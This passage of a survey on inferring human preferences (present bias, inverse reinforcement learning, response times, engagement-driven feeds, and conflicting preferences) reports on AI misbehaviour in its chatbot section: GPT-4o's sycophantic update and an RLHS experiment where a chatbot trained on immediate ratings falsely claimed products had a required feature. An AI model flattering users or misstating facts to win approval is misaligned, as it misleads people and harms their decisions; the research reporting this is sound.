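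So the argument shows that an assistant needs assumptions about how people plan, but not that good ones are hard to find. Noisily rational choice is one such assumption. But it has to be right about the situations in which Nora makes mistakes, and the assistant can't tell from her behaviour whether it is.

### Two gym members who behave alike

Suppose the assistant knows exactly how a person plans. She is naive, weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), and chooses noisily with a known α. As in the earlier gym example, she chooses between buying a membership and going home, then between exercising for a later benefit and going home.

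Ana has the rewards from Skalse and Abate's example. Bea likes having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise, and gets nothing from it afterwards.

| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | +30 | 0 |
| Value of exercising, once she is a member | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 + 0/2 = −1 |
| Value of buying, at the start | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 | +1 + 0 = +1 |
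| Undiscounted total if she buys and exercises | +13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total if she buys and goes home | −1 | +1 |

Going home is worth 0 to both Ana and Bea, whether they are deciding to buy or to exercise. When Ana buys, she expects to exercise. Bea expects to go home, because when she buys, she values exercising later at −1/2. But buying is worth +1 to both, and exercising once they are members is worth −1 to both. At α = 1, each of them buys 73% of the time and, having bought, exercises 27% of the time. Their probabilities also match at every other α. The last step is worth 30 to one and 0 to the other, but only one action is available there, so they behave the same way.

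Without discounting, Ana should buy the membership and exercise, and Bea should buy it and go home. A reminder that gets Ana to exercise leaves her 14 better off, but the same reminder leaves Bea 1 worse off. If the assistant starts with even odds between Ana and Bea, those odds will be the same after it has watched for ten years.

There are infinitely many such people. Let the later benefit be B and the reward for exercising be −1 − B/2. With discounting, exercising is then worth −1 to a member whatever B is, and for each B we can choose a reward for buying that keeps the value of buying at +1. Without discounting, exercising is worth B/2 − 1 to a member. If B is −20, she enjoys the session (+9) but suffers more for it afterwards (−20), so the assistant should not encourage her to exercise.

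### What Skalse and Abate proved

Under noisily rational choice, the probability of an action depends only on how its value compares with the values of the other actions available in the same state, so adding 5 to all of them does not change the probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that, for noisy naive and noisy sophisticated people, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if, in each state, their action values differ by the same amount for every action. This amount can vary between states, and for any choice of amounts, one can construct a matching reward function by working backwards from the end of the episode.

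For an exponential discounter, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the assistant plans with the same δ, because all the matching reward functions rank every policy in the same order. The ambiguity matters when the assistant uses the inferred rewards with a different discount function, for example to work out what Ana would do if she didn't discount.

One of their theorems gives a condition on the one-step discount ratio, d(1)/d(0), which is the weight of a reward one step away divided by the weight of a reward now. The ratio is 1/2 for the gym members and βδ for a β–δ discounter. If the assistant plans for the person with an exponential discount factor that differs from this ratio, then for every reward function she might have, another produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy. This holds in nearly every environment, since it requires only that at least one non-final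 state be more likely after one action than after another.

If the discount factor equals the ratio, this theorem doesn't apply, but the ambiguity may remain. With a discount factor of 1/2, neither Ana nor Bea should exercise after buying, but Bea should buy and Ana should not. Another theorem covers such cases. If two discount functions differ at any delay that an episode could reach, then in some environment behaviour under one does not determine the right policy under the other.

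Being sophisticated doesn't help. A sophisticated Ana foresees that she won't exercise, so buying is worth −1 to her. She behaves exactly like a sophisticated person with rewards of −1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 afterwards, who has no reason to buy or exercise.

The theorems assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, that the assistant knows the probability that each action leads to each new state, and that it has seen the person's whole policy. They also treat every reward function as possible. This last assumption is the weakest, because the theorems prove only that an alternative explanation of the behaviour exists, not that it is true of anyone. An assistant that knows few people enjoy owning an unused membership can reasonably infer that Ana probably doesn't either, but its confidence comes entirely from that background knowledge, not from watching her.

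### Good predictions from the wrong model

The gym members would be a problem even for an assistant with a perfect human model, and no assistant will have one. A developer can usually check a model only by how well it predicts actions. Steinhardt and Evans explain why predictive accuracy is a poor test of whether the model has the person's values right, using the earlier example of a person who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100.

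Suppose model A has the person's goal right but describes her decision-making only vaguely, and gives each day's action a probability of 94%. Model B wrongly treats her as liking boring work, and gives a boring day a probability of 99% and anything else 1%. The probability of the full record, 99 boring days and one other, is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, under A, and 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.4%, under B. The data favour B by nearly two to one, although B is wrong about what she wants.

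Detailed behaviour might identify B, since someone who works towards a goal does the boring work differently from someone who enjoys it. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge this but are wary of relying on it. They point out that although linguists describe sentences as trees, models that treated language as a sequence of words were for a long time better at predicting the next word. They suggest testing a model mainly on the few predictions that depend closely on the person's goals. For Nora, that means her choices at the corner by the doughnut shop rather than the other forty steps of her walk.

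An assistant can also make errors that have nothing to do with discounting. If someone walks to a café that has closed, an assistant that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she likes walking. If someone keeps forgetting passwords, it may infer that she likes resetting them. It may also infer that she turned down an option she never had. Records of behaviour can be misleading too. A student's laptop logs months of reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed, so the work appears to have no purpose. Data that cover many people for a few minutes each are worse, because they don't show how any one person carries out a plan over time.

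*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to reduce the mismatch between a model of a person's behaviour and their actual behaviour: adding detail to the model by hand and learning the model from data. Neither removes the mismatch entirely, so it matters how much damage a small one can do.

### How large the error can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they are opposites. Two unrelated (perpendicular) reward functions are about 0.71 apart. If the assistant is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, nothing can guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one.

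A tiny error can matter this much because large rewards can nearly cancel. Suppose an action gives a reward of −990 now and 1,000 one step later. At a discount factor of δ = 0.99, this exchange is worth nothing (990 − 990 = 0), so adding it to a reward function changes no behaviour. At δ = 0.98 it is worth −10. If the rewards are −99,000 and 100,000, the same error of 0.01 in δ changes the exchange's value by 1,000. The exchange can be arbitrarily large, so no error in δ is small enough to be safe. Real choices can have a similar structure. Saving for retirement and training for a career both involve large sacrifices now and large benefits later.

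Skalse and Abate also show that the gap between assumed and actual behaviour can be arbitrarily small while the inferred reward function is almost the opposite of the true one. Such errors need not do much harm. Two people with weak, opposite preferences about an outcome both choose almost at random, so the assistant may confuse them, but neither has much at stake. An error in α is harmless by this measure because it only multiplies all the rewards by a constant. It still matters if the assistant has to decide whether a preference is strong enough to justify interrupting the person.

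Hong and colleagues were more optimistic, because of their theorem that ties the error in the inferred reward to the error in the human model. They also derived a formula for people who discount more steeply than the model assumes. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed δ of 0.99 and a true δ of 0.9, the formula limits the divergence between the model and the person to

2 × 2 × 1 × 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 360.

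Even a divergence of 5 would mean that the model typically gives the person's actions less than 1% of their true probability, so the formula provides no useful guarantee for this person.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then had a program infer the pad's position from the policy's behaviour. As they moved the program's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy, its error fell, and small mismatches between the model and the policy never caused large errors.

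Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and measure error by squared distance. By that measure, rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 are close even though they are opposites, and rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart even though they rank everything the same way. Another, simpler reason the conclusions differ is that some experiments restricted the possible rewards. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was a single number for the pad's position, so large rewards could not cancel each other out. Chan and colleagues, who found that the right bias at the wrong strength was often good enough, allowed only 64 candidate reward functions in each of their small problems.

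Together, the results suggest that an assistant can tolerate an imperfect model of the human if it considers only a short list of plausible preferences. A flexible reward function, such as a large neural network, gives much less protection because it can represent the cancelling rewards as easily as the sensible ones.

### Changing the situation, asking, and listening to plans

Watching Ana at the gym will never distinguish her from Bea, so the assistant needs another kind of evidence. It could offer members a binding booking for a session one step ahead. At the time of booking, exercising is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2 to Ana and −1/2 to Bea. At α = 1, Ana books 88% of the time and Bea 38%.

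Besides separating the two of them, this new choice gives the assistant a second equation for Ana. If x is the reward for exercising and B the later benefit, the equations are x + B/2 = −1 and x/2 + B/3 = 2, and the only solution is x = −16 and B = 30. If the assistant wrongly discounted by 1/(1 + t/2), it would infer −33 and 48, which are well off, but it would still correctly conclude that exercise is good for her. A well-chosen pair of situations can therefore make the inference much less fragile than it is in the worst case.

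The other evidence that well-chosen situations help comes from simulations, such as Dubey and colleagues' tests with deeper planning problems. Varying the situation also has a limit in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing a perfect planner in enough different environments settles everything about her rewards except their scale and a constant. It never settles whether she is a maximiser or a minimiser. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so the assistant can't safely combine evidence from Ana's gym visits and her pension choices.

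The assistant could also ask her whether she would be glad, a month later, to have exercised. Suppose people answer this correctly 80% of the time. One answer then moves the odds between Ana and Bea from 1:1 to 4:1, further than observing any number of gym visits could. Asking again adds less information, because someone who misjudges herself will probably give the same wrong answer.

Answering a question is behaviour too, so the assistant has to assume something about how people produce their answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. The same problem makes it hard to measure how much asking helps. Chan and colleagues point out that if experimenters rely on people's reports to find their true rewards, any mistake in interpreting the reports also spoils the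 test.

Stated plans are especially useful with naive people. When Ana buys her membership she says she will exercise, and Bea, if she is honest, says she won't. Ana's plan is a bad forecast, but it shows what she prefers when exercising is still in the future. In the larger family of gym members, a plan to exercise shows that the later benefit is above 6. Not having such a plan is weaker evidence, because without discounting a member should exercise whenever the benefit is above 2. Plans reveal less about sophisticated people, who correctly say that they won't exercise whether or not they wish they would. These results are calculated from the model, and it is an open question how well they hold for real people's plans.

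### What response times add

The time someone takes to choose can show how strong a preference is. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Let v be how much more the café is worth to Nora than the doughnut. Her running total of evidence starts at 0 and rises on average by v per unit of time, with noise of variance 1 per unit of time. She chooses the café if the total reaches +a first, and the doughnut if it reaches −a first. A larger a means she is more cautious.

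If she chooses the café with probability P, her total ends at an average of aP − a(1 − P) = a(2P − 1). The noise averages out to zero, so this must equal v times the average time she takes. Therefore

average time = a(2P − 1)/v.

In this model P is 1/(1 + exp(−2av)), which is noisily rational choice with α = 2a. The choice sharpness is just the distance between the two boundaries. With a = 1, the formulas give:

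| Strength of preference, v | Chooses the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

A stronger preference brings her to a boundary sooner. Choices are more informative than response times when preferences are weak, because the time then hardly changes with the strength of the preference, but response times are more informative when preferences are strong, because she then almost always picks the better option. At v = 5 she picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, so it would take a very long record of choices to distinguish v = 5 from v = 3, but only a few dozen response times.

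Rearranging the formula gives v = a(2P − 1)/(average time), so the average choice, counted as +1 or −1, divided by the average time is proportional to the strength of preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this ratio for a model that has to adapt to a new kind of person from a few examples, without retraining. The paper proves that a model cannot adapt to every unseen person from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The proof assumes that several people share the same preferences, so that their times can be averaged.

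*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also uses the drift-diffusion model to add response times to the choice rule that developers normally use to learn from ratings. The extended rule reduces to the usual one if the times are ignored, so developers can keep their existing data and methods. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats fast answers as a sign of strong preference, and cites evidence that models generalise better when they learn the strength of preferences as well as their direction.

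*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) studies choices pooled from anonymous people who disagree. Suppose 80% of them slightly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and 20% strongly prefer answer B (v = 3). About 59% of the choices are for A, although the average preference is for B. But choices for B take 0.64 on average and choices for A take 0.92, and the shorter times for B are evidence of a minority with a strong preference. The paper uses response times to estimate the average preference, which can't be estimated from anonymous choices alone.

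In the most relevant test for an assistant like Nora's, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which real people chose between earlier and later rewards. It found that using response times gave accurate predictions and changed the estimated preferences. The method also works with some alternatives to the drift-diffusion model. Many existing experiments could be reanalysed this way, because their software recorded response times even if nobody planned to use them.

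It is well established that people choose faster when the rewards differ more. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) cites experiments that found this, and builds it into a model of people who are still learning how rewarding each option is. But other things affect speed too, and an assistant that ignores them will mistake haste and habit for strong preference. If Nora is in a hurry and halves her a to 0.5, her decision time with a weak preference of v = 0.5 is only 0.24, which is shorter than with a strong preference of v = 3 when she is careful. The assistant can detect her haste from her choices, because she now picks the better option only 62% of the time. Habit can also start her closer to one boundary, and her response time includes the time she needs to read the message before she starts to decide.

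Response times also don't distinguish Ana from Bea. The drift depends on the difference in value at the moment of choice, which is the same for both, so they take equally long. If Nora chooses a doughnut instantly, her speed shows how much she wants it now, but not whether she will be glad she had it.

### Signs that the model is wrong

An assistant can't compare its inferences with Nora's true reward function, but it can look for symptoms of a bad human model. It won't detect a case like Ana and Bea's this way, because a correct model fits both people perfectly.

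- Her errors point in the same direction or cluster in one place. If most of the model's surprises happen within sight of food, they aren't random noise.
- One new action overturns the explanation, as happened when Steinhardt and Evans' simulated procrastinator finally did her task.
- The inferred preferences change a lot when the developer slightly changes the assumed discounting, but the predictions hardly change. The data are then not what determines the preferences.
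- The model predicts routine days well and fails when a delay, a price or the amount of information changes.
- The inferred rewards are odd, such as a love of resetting passwords, or very large costs and benefits that nearly cancel.
- The response times don't fit. If the model has her almost indifferent and she answers at once every time, she may have a strong preference that the model has missed, or she may be acting out of habit.
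- She disagrees when the assistant tells her what it thinks she wants. She may be wrong about herself, but the assistant should have some evidence of that beyond the behaviour it is trying to explain.

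## Learning from clicks, ratings and other immediate reactions

An assistant can look for these symptoms only if its developers have given it an explicit human model. Most systems that learn from people on a large scale are built instead on the implicit assumption that people want whatever they react well to. A video site counts the minutes people watch, a news feed counts clicks and replies, and a chatbot's developers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The software tries variations and keeps the ones that get a better reaction.

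This is enough to make a system serve momentary impulses even if nobody wants it to. Suppose a video site tests two ways of choosing what to play next. Nora means to watch for ten minutes. She watches for ten with the first method and forty with the second, so the site keeps the second. The test can't distinguish videos she was glad to watch from videos she couldn't stop watching.

### An impulsive and a reflective system

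*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. The model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so greed can't explain what goes wrong. Each user has an impulsive system (system 1) and a reflective one (system 2), like the dieter in the two-self model of doughnuts and smoothies, but here the impulsive system acts first.

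After each post or video, system 1 finds it appealing with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until system 2 has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Later items are worth nothing to it. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

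The first part of a session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them gains the user v − W. System 1 then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those loses W. Therefore

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user's welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees all this when deciding whether to visit at all, and stays away if the welfare would be negative. The platform sees only the session length. With W = 1, v = 1.4 and q = 0.9, the formulas give:

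| Moreishness, p | Average items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises session length will choose p = 0.8, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. If it raises p further, the user quits without warning after a long period of rising engagement. Better content can also lengthen sessions. With p = 0 and q raised to about 0.923, sessions also last 13 items and look the same in the platform's data, but the user's welfare is 5.2 instead of 1.

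Moreish content isn't always bad for people, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v = 1.4 + 0.4p, welfare rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero at p = 0.88, where sessions are longest, at 17.5 items. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills any bowl that the guests empty. Refilling is fine if the bowl holds salad, but guests who can't stop eating crisps may want the host to take the bowl away.

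Return visits can be more informative than session length. Suppose Nora's time is worth 1 on quiet days and 1.2 on busy days. At p = 0, a visit is worth 4 on a quiet day and 2 on a busy one, so she visits on both. At p = 0.75, it is worth 1 on a quiet day and −1.6 on a busy one, so she visits only on quiet days. Longer but rarer visits are a warning sign. This sign is reliable only if system 2 decides when to visit, because someone who opens the app out of habit will keep coming back.

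### Steering the algorithm

A user might still be able to train a platform that keeps maximising engagement. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of singer X, whose songs are distracting. The person's reflective system decides whether to play what the music service recommends, and the impulsive system decides how long to keep listening.

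The algorithm is designed to maximise total listening. It has no direct information on whether the listener is this worker or someone who really wants to hear X, so it updates its estimate each time the listener accepts or refuses a recommendation. Shirali models this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best response. The users lead by committing to how often they will accept each kind of music, and the algorithm responds to the habits it finds in its data.

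Suppose X keeps the worker listening for 20 minutes on average, and calm music for 10. If the worker always accepts X, the algorithm does best by recommending X. If the worker accepts X less than half the time, calm music brings in more listening. But the algorithm first has to learn which kind of listener the worker is. If workers who often turn down X are common enough, it can recommend calm music from the start. Otherwise it starts with X, and the worker has to give up some enjoyment by turning down X to correct it.

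Let X be worth 8 to the worker and calm music 10, and let the worker discount each later recommendation by δ. Accepting X every time is worth 8/(1 − δ). Refusing it is worth nothing now, but people who want X never refuse, so one refusal identifies the worker. Calm music follows from then on, worth 10δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is therefore better if δ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the person takes into account. The horizon has to be longer than

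10/(10 − 8) = 5.

In general, the threshold is the value of the better content divided by the difference between the two values. If X were worth 9, the threshold would be 10, and if X were worth 5, it would be 2. Steering takes the most foresight when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, although users then lose less by not steering. Users with a long enough horizon accept a one-time loss to correct the algorithm, while those with a shorter horizon keep accepting X and lose 2 on every recommendation.

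Shirali's users discount exponentially, and present bias would make steering harder. With δ = 0.9, the worker's horizon is 10, which is long enough to make refusing X worthwhile. Refusing X loses the worker 8 now but gains 2 on each later recommendation, and these gains have a discounted total of 18. A worker with a β of 0.4 values them at only 7.2, and so plays X. If naive, this worker also expects to refuse X next time, and may keep expecting this while playing X each time.

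A button for showing disinterest shortens the required horizon. The worker can press it and still play X a little under half the time, so correcting the algorithm no longer means giving up X completely. If pressing the button costs 0.5, the threshold falls to

(10 − 8 × 10/20 + 0.5)/(10 − 8) = 3.25.

Shirali calls this costly signalling, but in his formula the cost itself doesn't help, and a button that cost almost nothing would lower the threshold to about 3. The button helps because it lets people show what they want separately from what they consume. It helps least with the most compulsive content. If X kept the worker listening ten times as long as calm music does, the threshold would fall only from 5 to 4.85, because the worker would still have to refuse X more than nine times in ten.

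These results are purely theoretical. They assume that users know how rewarding each kind of content is and that the algorithm knows the users' strategies. Shirali suggests that chatbots could raise the same problem. For example, a therapy chatbot that keeps validating a person's feelings may prolong the conversation while delaying their progress.

### Feeds that rank by engagement or by stated preference

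In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people want what an engagement-based feed shows them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets the site's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and rated how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

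The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

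Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Nobody used this feed in daily life, and it drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a real feed based on stated preferences might turn out quite differently.

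Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested this more directly in an experiment with 6,488 people. They compared live recommendations based on people's actual preferences with ones based on the preferences people ideally wanted to have. The recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off and were more likely to feel their time was well spent. A company that chose between the two systems by clicks would have picked the one its users found less worthwhile.

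Engagement counts can also fail to reflect a feed's effect on its users. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). Seeing fewer hostile partisan posts made people feel warmer towards the other side, and seeing more had the opposite effect. Neither change significantly affected how often they reposted or favourited posts.

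A much larger experiment suggests that platforms can change their ranking without losing engagement. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reports on 9,386 people on three platforms who kept their usual feeds or got one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The alternatives reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. None of them ranked posts by stated preference, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing that would also preserve engagement.

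### Chatbots and the thumbs-up

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

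OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. During training, several reward signals combine to determine which answers the model becomes more likely to give. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. This was an early assessment, and changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

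The checks before release had a similar weakness, because they relied partly on user approval, which had also influenced the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive reactions.

Experiments confirm that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated over-agreeable answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and placed more trust in the model that gave them. The appeal of a warm manner may not last, though. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants were at first captivated by AI that sought a relationship with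 them, but its appeal declined over the month-long study, while their ratings of its helpfulness stayed steady. A test that lasts a few days would therefore overestimate how much people like such a chatbot.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on a new kind of immediate reaction, the person's next message. Suppose someone asks for a one-word answer, gets a paragraph, and complains. The method adds the complaint to the model's context, checks which words of the original answer become less likely, and uses this to train the model. This should work well for mistakes that people notice at once. But if they reply to flattery with thanks, or haven't yet acted on bad advice, their next message provides no correction.

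### Ratings after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the rating. Someone who rates shopping advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, so a chatbot can improve its rating by making the products sound better than they are. In their method, the shopper makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and the shopper then rates the advice. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the products, so exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's rating, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

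Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated shoppers. They scored a purchase at −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed, and at up to 1 if it had the feature, with cheaper products scoring higher. Buying nothing scored 0. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero. In one case, a chatbot trained this way falsely told a shopper that two products had the required 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on ratings given in hindsight correctly said that no product did.

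They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 real people, half of whom used each one:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

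The immediate ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot was much worse. But the experimenters told participants what to look for, and people made bad purchases because they had false information. A later rating could record that Nora regrets eating a doughnut, but she already knows what a doughnut is, so better information wouldn't remove the temptation.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, used a browser extension to collect delayed ratings in everyday life. It asked people to rate a chatbot conversation, and asked again when an email on a related topic suggested that they might have acted on the conversation. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They lowered their rating of how much they trusted an answer 32 times and raised it 8 times. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace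 policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

The study is too small to show how common such changes are. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among five measures (p = 0.045). If the measures were independent and nothing had really changed, at least one would still reach that level of significance about a fifth of the time.

### When the considered answer is biased too

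Asking people later, or asking what they ideally want, introduces other errors. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. Being asked can also change people's opinions. One of the eight participants in the browser study said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of the chatbot's tendency to agree with them, so the questions may have caused some of the fall in trust.

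Delayed ratings also depend partly on luck. If Nora's assistant recommends a reliable café and the cook is ill that day, Nora may give the advice a low rating. A chatbot with millions of users can reduce this problem by averaging their ratings, but an assistant that learns only from Nora has few ratings to average.

People may also give answers that sound respectable. Someone who asks for documentaries may want to be the kind of person who watches them, and then find the resulting feed dull. Khambatta and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because people who have just seen recommendations based on their ideals may feel they ought to say their time was well spent.

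The tweets that Milli and colleagues' participants asked for included plenty of attacks on the other political side, so the participants were not simply trying to sound virtuous. But Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined people's own group by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from that group. One explanation is that people favour their political side deliberately and their racial or religious group only on impulse. Another is that they will admit to the first kind of favouritism but not the second, and the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

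Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to look good by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose more reliable sources than those in an engagement-based feed, and found the result more satisfying. Designing for someone else spares people from describing themselves, but it may introduce a different bias, because they start to judge what is proper for others to see. The researchers also selected people whose stated preferences differed from their behaviour, so the study can't show how common that gap is.

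A more practical problem with stated goals is that people leave things out. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post they hadn't considered. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, and 29% preferred the one built from their first description. The others revised their descriptions alone, with similar instructions, and were split almost evenly between the feeds built from their revised and first descriptions. People needed specific questions and examples, not just instructions to think harder.

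People can use explicit controls to correct a system directly, but they may also use them to choose what flatters them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let users choose between several default personalities. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. Most people who could choose a response style picked the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood rather than because it gave better advice. In the three-week study, people who used sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions and nearly as likely to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

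A developer can reduce these problems by letting the considered answer determine what the user gets. For example, Nora could choose each Sunday which feed she will get for the coming week. If she asks for documentaries only because it sounds good, she will have a dull week and a reason to change her answer. If she still chooses them after several weeks of watching, it is less likely that she is asking for them only because it sounds good.

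## Deciding which of the person's preferences to serve

A person can sincerely make conflicting choices at different times, and an assistant can't determine from more data which one to act on. Suppose Nora has an assistant that can pay from her account. Last week she told it not to let her spend more than $100 a week on clothes. Tonight she asks it to lift the limit so she can buy a $150 jacket.

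The jacket would bring her enjoyment worth 10 tonight. If she doesn't buy it, the money will go towards a weekend away next week, worth 12. Let each time step be a week, δ be 1, and β be 0.75, the pooled estimate for non-monetary rewards. Last week both options were in the future, so she valued the jacket at 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and the weekend at 0.75 × 12 = 9. Tonight she values the jacket at 10 and the weekend still at 9. Her ranking has reversed, so somebody has to decide which ranking the assistant should follow.

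### Five possible objectives

Let uₜ be how good week t is for her, and let Vₛ be the value of a plan as she sees it in week s:

Vₛ = uₛ + β(δuₛ₊₁ + δ²uₛ₊₂ + …).

| Objective | How it ranks plans | Jacket | Weekend | Tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | By the sum of δᵗuₜ, as if β were 1 | 10 | 12 | Keep the limit |
| Preferences when she asked for help | By Vₛ, where s is the week of the request | 7.5 | 9 | Keep the limit |
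| Choice-based criterion | x beats y only if she never chooses y when x is available | – | – | No ranking |
| Preferences endorsed on reflection | By what she would choose under stated conditions of reflection | – | – | Depends on her answer |
| Deference to present choice | By Vₛ, where s is this week | 10 | 9 | Lift the limit |

The long-run criterion agrees with the preferences Nora had when she asked for help, but only because she asked before she saw the jacket. If she had first asked the assistant tonight, to help pay for the jacket, her request would have been present-biased. Serving the preferences behind that request would mean buying the jacket, which the long-run criterion rules out.

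*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) introduced the choice-based criterion. Bernheim and Rangel wanted a standard that never overrules a person's choices, and they treat the time of a choice as a condition under which it is made rather than a feature of the options. Nora's two answers therefore count as conflicting evidence about the same jacket and weekend.

They also work out what the criterion implies for a β–δ discounter who foresees her own choices. Plan A beats plan B if and only if A's value at the outset, discounted by βδ at every step, exceeds B's value under her usual weights. Seen from last week, the weekend is two steps away, so it counts for 0.75² × 12 = 6.75, which is too little to beat the jacket's 7.5. The jacket doesn't beat the weekend either, since 7.5 is less than the weekend's 9 under her usual weights.

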